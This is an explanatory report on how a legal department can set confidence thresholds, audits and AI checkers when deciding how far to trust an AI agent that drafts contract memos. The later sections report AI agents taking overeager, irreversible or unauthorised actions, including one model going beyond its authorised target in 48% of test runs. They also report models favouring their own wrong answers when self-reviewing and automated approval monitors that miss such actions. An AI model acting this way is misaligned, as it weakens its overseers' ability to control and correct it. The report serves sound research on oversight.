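To reduce the number of memos people read, a department can give each one a confidence score and send a lawyer only those below a threshold. If she always corrects the errors she is sent, *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that the cheapest threshold is:

threshold = 1 − (cost of human review ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs $150 and an error costs $5,000, as in the earlier example, she should read every memo with less than a 97% chance of being right. If she finds only 70% of errors, the threshold falls to about 96% because each review prevents less harm. The scores also have to be accurate. If they are five points too high, a memo with a 92% chance of being right will be scored 97% and go unread. Each such memo will save the company $150 in review but cost it an average of $400 in errors.

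A department can raise the threshold to correct confidence scores that are consistently too high, but it can't correct weak discrimination, where good and bad memos get much the same scores. The table shows the effect of discrimination on the review of 1,000 memos, 100 of them wrong, if a lawyer reads those with the lowest scores first and finds every error in the memos she reads. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong memos follow overlapping bell curves. The most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker had a discrimination score of 0.54.

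| Memos the lawyer reads | Errors left, discrimination 0.88 | Errors left, discrimination 0.54 | Errors left, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 28 | 76 | 80 |
| 500 | 6 | 45 | 50 |
| 800 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

To leave only ten errors, she would have to read about 410 memos if the score had a discrimination of 0.88, and about 875 if it had 0.54. She would have to read 900 if she chose them at random, so the weaker score would save her only about 25 memos.

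The 0.88 comes from *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026). Alves and Vermeersch trained a simple scorer to predict from a small model's internal state whether its answer was right. About 81% of the model's answers were right, and they wanted 95% accuracy among the answers that no person would check. With the trained scorer, 62% of answers could skip human checking at that standard. When they instead asked the model to judge each answer in a separate call, only 0.5% could.

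Those self-judged scores were better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 7 points, compared with 22 for the trained scorer. But they took only 13 values across 10,705 answers, so no threshold could separate the good answers from the bad. The trained scorer would probably do worse in an office, because almost all the test questions asked for a fact from a short passage, and it did only modestly well on unfamiliar sets of questions.

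Clinicians checking an AI's reading of patients' treatment histories had a similar problem with its self-reported confidence. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), 96% of the model's confidence ratings were 8 or more out of 10. To reduce errors to 5%, clinicians had to review 82% of patients if they chose them at random, 62% if they started with the model's least confident cases, and 45% if they used a selection method designed for the task.

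A threshold that works on old files may fail on new ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes choosing the threshold on one set of documents and testing it on another. Under its rule, people keep reviewing everything if no threshold holds both errors and workload within limits set beforehand. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the procedure, but the rule would stop a team from lowering its standard after a disappointing test.

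Even a well-chosen threshold misses mistakes that an agent makes with high confidence. If the agent overlooks the clause about which document prevails, the oversight won't lower its confidence, so its memo will pass. The department will find such errors only if someone also reads some of the memos that pass.

### Auditing a random sample

A lawyer can audit the agent by taking a random sample of the files it handled alone and comparing each memo with the contract. If she picks files that look odd instead, she may find more errors, but she can't use the result to estimate how many errors are in the rest.

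If the agent gets a share p of files wrong, the chance that n random files are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, 300 files would all be correct only about 5% of the time. So if a lawyer who never misses an error checks 300 files and finds none, the department can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general:

upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (clean files × detection rate)

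| Files checked, no errors found | Upper limit if the lawyer finds every error | Upper limit if she finds 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.14% |

A lawyer who catches 70% of errors must check about 430 memos without finding one to support the claim that the error rate is under 1%. The department can estimate her detection rate by planting errors in some of the memos. If a checker who catches every error finds one error in 300 memos, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%.

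The department should also fix the number of files in advance. An agent with a 1% error rate has only a 5% chance of passing a 300-file audit, but if the department repeats the audit ten times, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%. At $150 a file, 300 checks cost $45,000 and 3,000 cost $450,000, so most departments will have to accept "under 1%" on small contracts.

The count of clean files starts again when the model changes, because those files show only what the old model did. The new model may be better on average but fail on clauses that the old one handled correctly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI systems that review code and found that some newer models missed up to 8.9% of the bugs their predecessors had caught, even though they caught more overall. Changes to the agent's tools or playbook can have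 the same effect.

The count also restarts when a new type of file arrives, because the agent may do worse on it. In the same study, AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code than on public projects. If only 20 of the 300 clean contracts were under foreign law, those 20 alone would show only that the error rate for such contracts is below about 14%.

After an upgrade, the department can run the new model on files it has already audited and quickly see what has got worse, because it knows the right answers. It still needs a fresh random sample, because it may have adjusted the playbook to suit the old files, and new contracts may raise different problems.

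Auditing less can increase the total work people do. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) used past fraud data to simulate a company that stopped reviewing groups of cases only once audits had shown this was safe. When the company audited 5% of automated cases, people reviewed 27.0% of all cases, because evidence came in too slowly to automate more. At 10% the total fell to 23.2%, but at 30% it rose to 37.6% because the audits took so much work. On two other sets of data the best rate was 20%, so each company has to find its own best rate.

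Audits are also a slow way to detect a change in the agent's error rate. Suppose a department handles 1,000 files a year and audits 10% of them, and an update raises the error rate to 5%. A lawyer who catches 70% of errors will, on average, find the first one after auditing about 29 files. By then three and a half months will have passed and about 14 files will contain errors. It therefore makes sense to audit far more than 10% of files in the weeks after an update.

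### Having another AI system check the work

An AI checker can read every file for much less than a lawyer costs. Suppose it reads each contract and memo, and a lawyer corrects every memo it rejects. The share of memos that are still wrong is:

errors left = agent's error rate × [shared + (1 − shared) × miss rate]

"Shared" is the proportion of the agent's errors that the checker misses because it has the same blind spot. If the agent gets 10% of files wrong, the checker misses 10% of those errors, and the two share no blind spots, 1% of files stay wrong. If they share a blind spot that covers half of the errors, the checker misses all of that half and 10% of the rest, which leaves 5.5% of files wrong. Even if the checker caught all of the rest, 5% would stay wrong.

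Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so shared errors may not fall as fast as overall error rates.

Using a checker from another developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same claims. They calculate how often two models accept the same false claim from each model's error rate, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors, ρ:

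both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, both accept the same one 4.2% of the time at 0.36 and 3.3% at 0.26, compared with 1% if their errors are independent. In the tests, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A department should therefore give a checker's accuracy more weight than its family.

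Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors were so correlated that nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the majority view only 90.9% of the time. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, though, so some of these errors may be differences of opinion.

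The risk is greatest when a model checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models wrong answers to questions about medical images without revealing which model had written them. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. Yet self-review is common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counted 166,442 code changes that the coding assistant Copilot had both written and reviewed, compared with 21,022 that Copilot had reviewed but other products had written.

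A model's review of its own work can still be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a checker has a narrower task than the author and can look up evidence the author never saw. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the code and documents found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the different model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's skill rather than from combining two models.

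How much AI reviewers catch depends heavily on the kind of error. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) used small programs with planted bugs, while Yang, He and colleagues used bugs that people had confirmed in real projects. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) collected agents' code changes that had passed the standard tests but failed stricter ones. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older models, without tools, on known defects. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave. These files resemble a legal playbook because no automatic test can show whether they are right.

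| What the AI had to find | Reviewer | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs in small programs | Several models | About 99% |
| Confirmed bugs in public projects | Claude Opus 5 | 71.9% |
| Faults in changes that had passed the standard tests | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 55% |
| Known defects, without tools | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | About 33% |
| Concerns people had raised about instruction files | Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code | 1.3% to 3.9% |

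In reaching the 99%, the reviewers also rejected 14% to 16% of correct programs. At 15%, a department with 900 correct memos would have to check 135 of them unnecessarily. The 55% may be too low, since for many of the faulty changes it was unclear whether the task required what the stricter tests checked. The share of confirmed bugs that AI reviewers caught rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months, and adding the bugs people had caught raised the total to 82.1%. The AI reviewers did worst on the kind of problem most relevant to contract memos. They rarely questioned whether an instruction was true, necessary or out of date, although people had. None of them used the newest models, but they had access to all the project's files, so missing context doesn't explain the result.

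The share of a code reviewer's comments that are useful is a poor guide to how many defects it misses. In Pereira and colleagues' test, 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. Developers can also deliberately make a reviewer comment less often. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower detection rate for its code reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms. Developers changed their code after 46% of its comments on changes written by Codex. The paper also warns that teams could mistake a review without comments for a guarantee.

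A department can expose some blind spots by asking the checker whether the main agreement prevails and, separately, whether the order form prevails. If the checker says yes to both, one answer must be wrong, and the department can send the file to a lawyer without knowing which. When Gorbett and colleagues tested this method, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models' written answers shared. The method can't catch the remaining errors because the wrong answers were consistent with each other.

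AI checkers can also approve actions. When Codex needs to go beyond its permissions, a separate agent can decide for the user whether to allow the action, based on what the user asked for and how much harm the action could do. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as changing the reviewer without expanding Codex's permissions. Of the 720 actions in the snapshot that went beyond the limits, the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. In tests with invented examples, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as irreversible operations nobody had requested.

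This check helped less with a stronger agent. On OpenAI's test of risky computer tasks, Auto-review reduced the rate of unsafe outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The mistakes a strong agent still makes may be ones that another model also misses. Auto-review also checks only actions that need approval, so it would not check a wrong contract term in a draft memo.

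### Widening autonomy after a record of success

A department can use these checks to decide when to supervise less. At first, lawyers read every memo, which also serves as an audit of every file. If they catch 70% of errors and find none in the memos on the first 430 standard supplier contracts, the department can let the agent handle confident memos on contracts under $10,000 alone. Lawyers then read the doubtful memos and a random tenth of the rest. After a serious error, or when there is a new model or a new type of contract, they return to reviewing all the affected files. The department should write these rules down before it starts, because a manager with a backlog will find reasons to reduce supervision too early.

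Anthropic gave its coding agent, Claude Code, more autonomy in stages. It first offered auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with an automated check, as a preview for Team customers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode only in isolated environments. The check missed 17% of real overeager actions in early tests, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual subscribers and Team customers, while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on.

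Anthropic based the change partly on its experiment with dangerous commands, in which the automated check did far better than human testers. It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm, so the difference may not be entirely due to auto mode. Anthropic improved the check after outside testers reported weaknesses, and the check's miss rate on their test cases fell from 12% to 7%.

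Claude loses the extra autonomy and goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and Claude can't make progress. The check never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The same product reduced the agent's autonomy for some users at the payroll company Gusto. Frequent approval requests had worn its engineers down, and they were starting to bypass the checks entirely. For those who had, switching to auto mode restored a check. Anthropic reports that this check has denied at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. That figure doesn't measure how many of the denials prevented harm.

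OpenAI tightened supervision when it released GPT-6 Astra, even though the model behaved better in tests than GPT-5.6 Sol. On difficult or impossible tasks, Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs, and Astra in none. But Astra is much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, so a mistake could do more damage. OpenAI therefore added monitoring that can pause a task until the user reviews the next action, and it acknowledges that this sometimes interrupts legitimate work. A legal department might likewise keep reviewing an agent with a clean record if it gave the agent power to sign contracts.

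VentureBeat's survey found that fewer companies allowed unreviewed changes, but it gives only totals and doesn't show what any company measured before changing its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly measured whether their agents took harmful or unauthorised actions. Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more code changes, but it doesn't say how many of those changes were wrong. A legal department can't use these figures to decide how many memos to read, so it will have to audit its own files.
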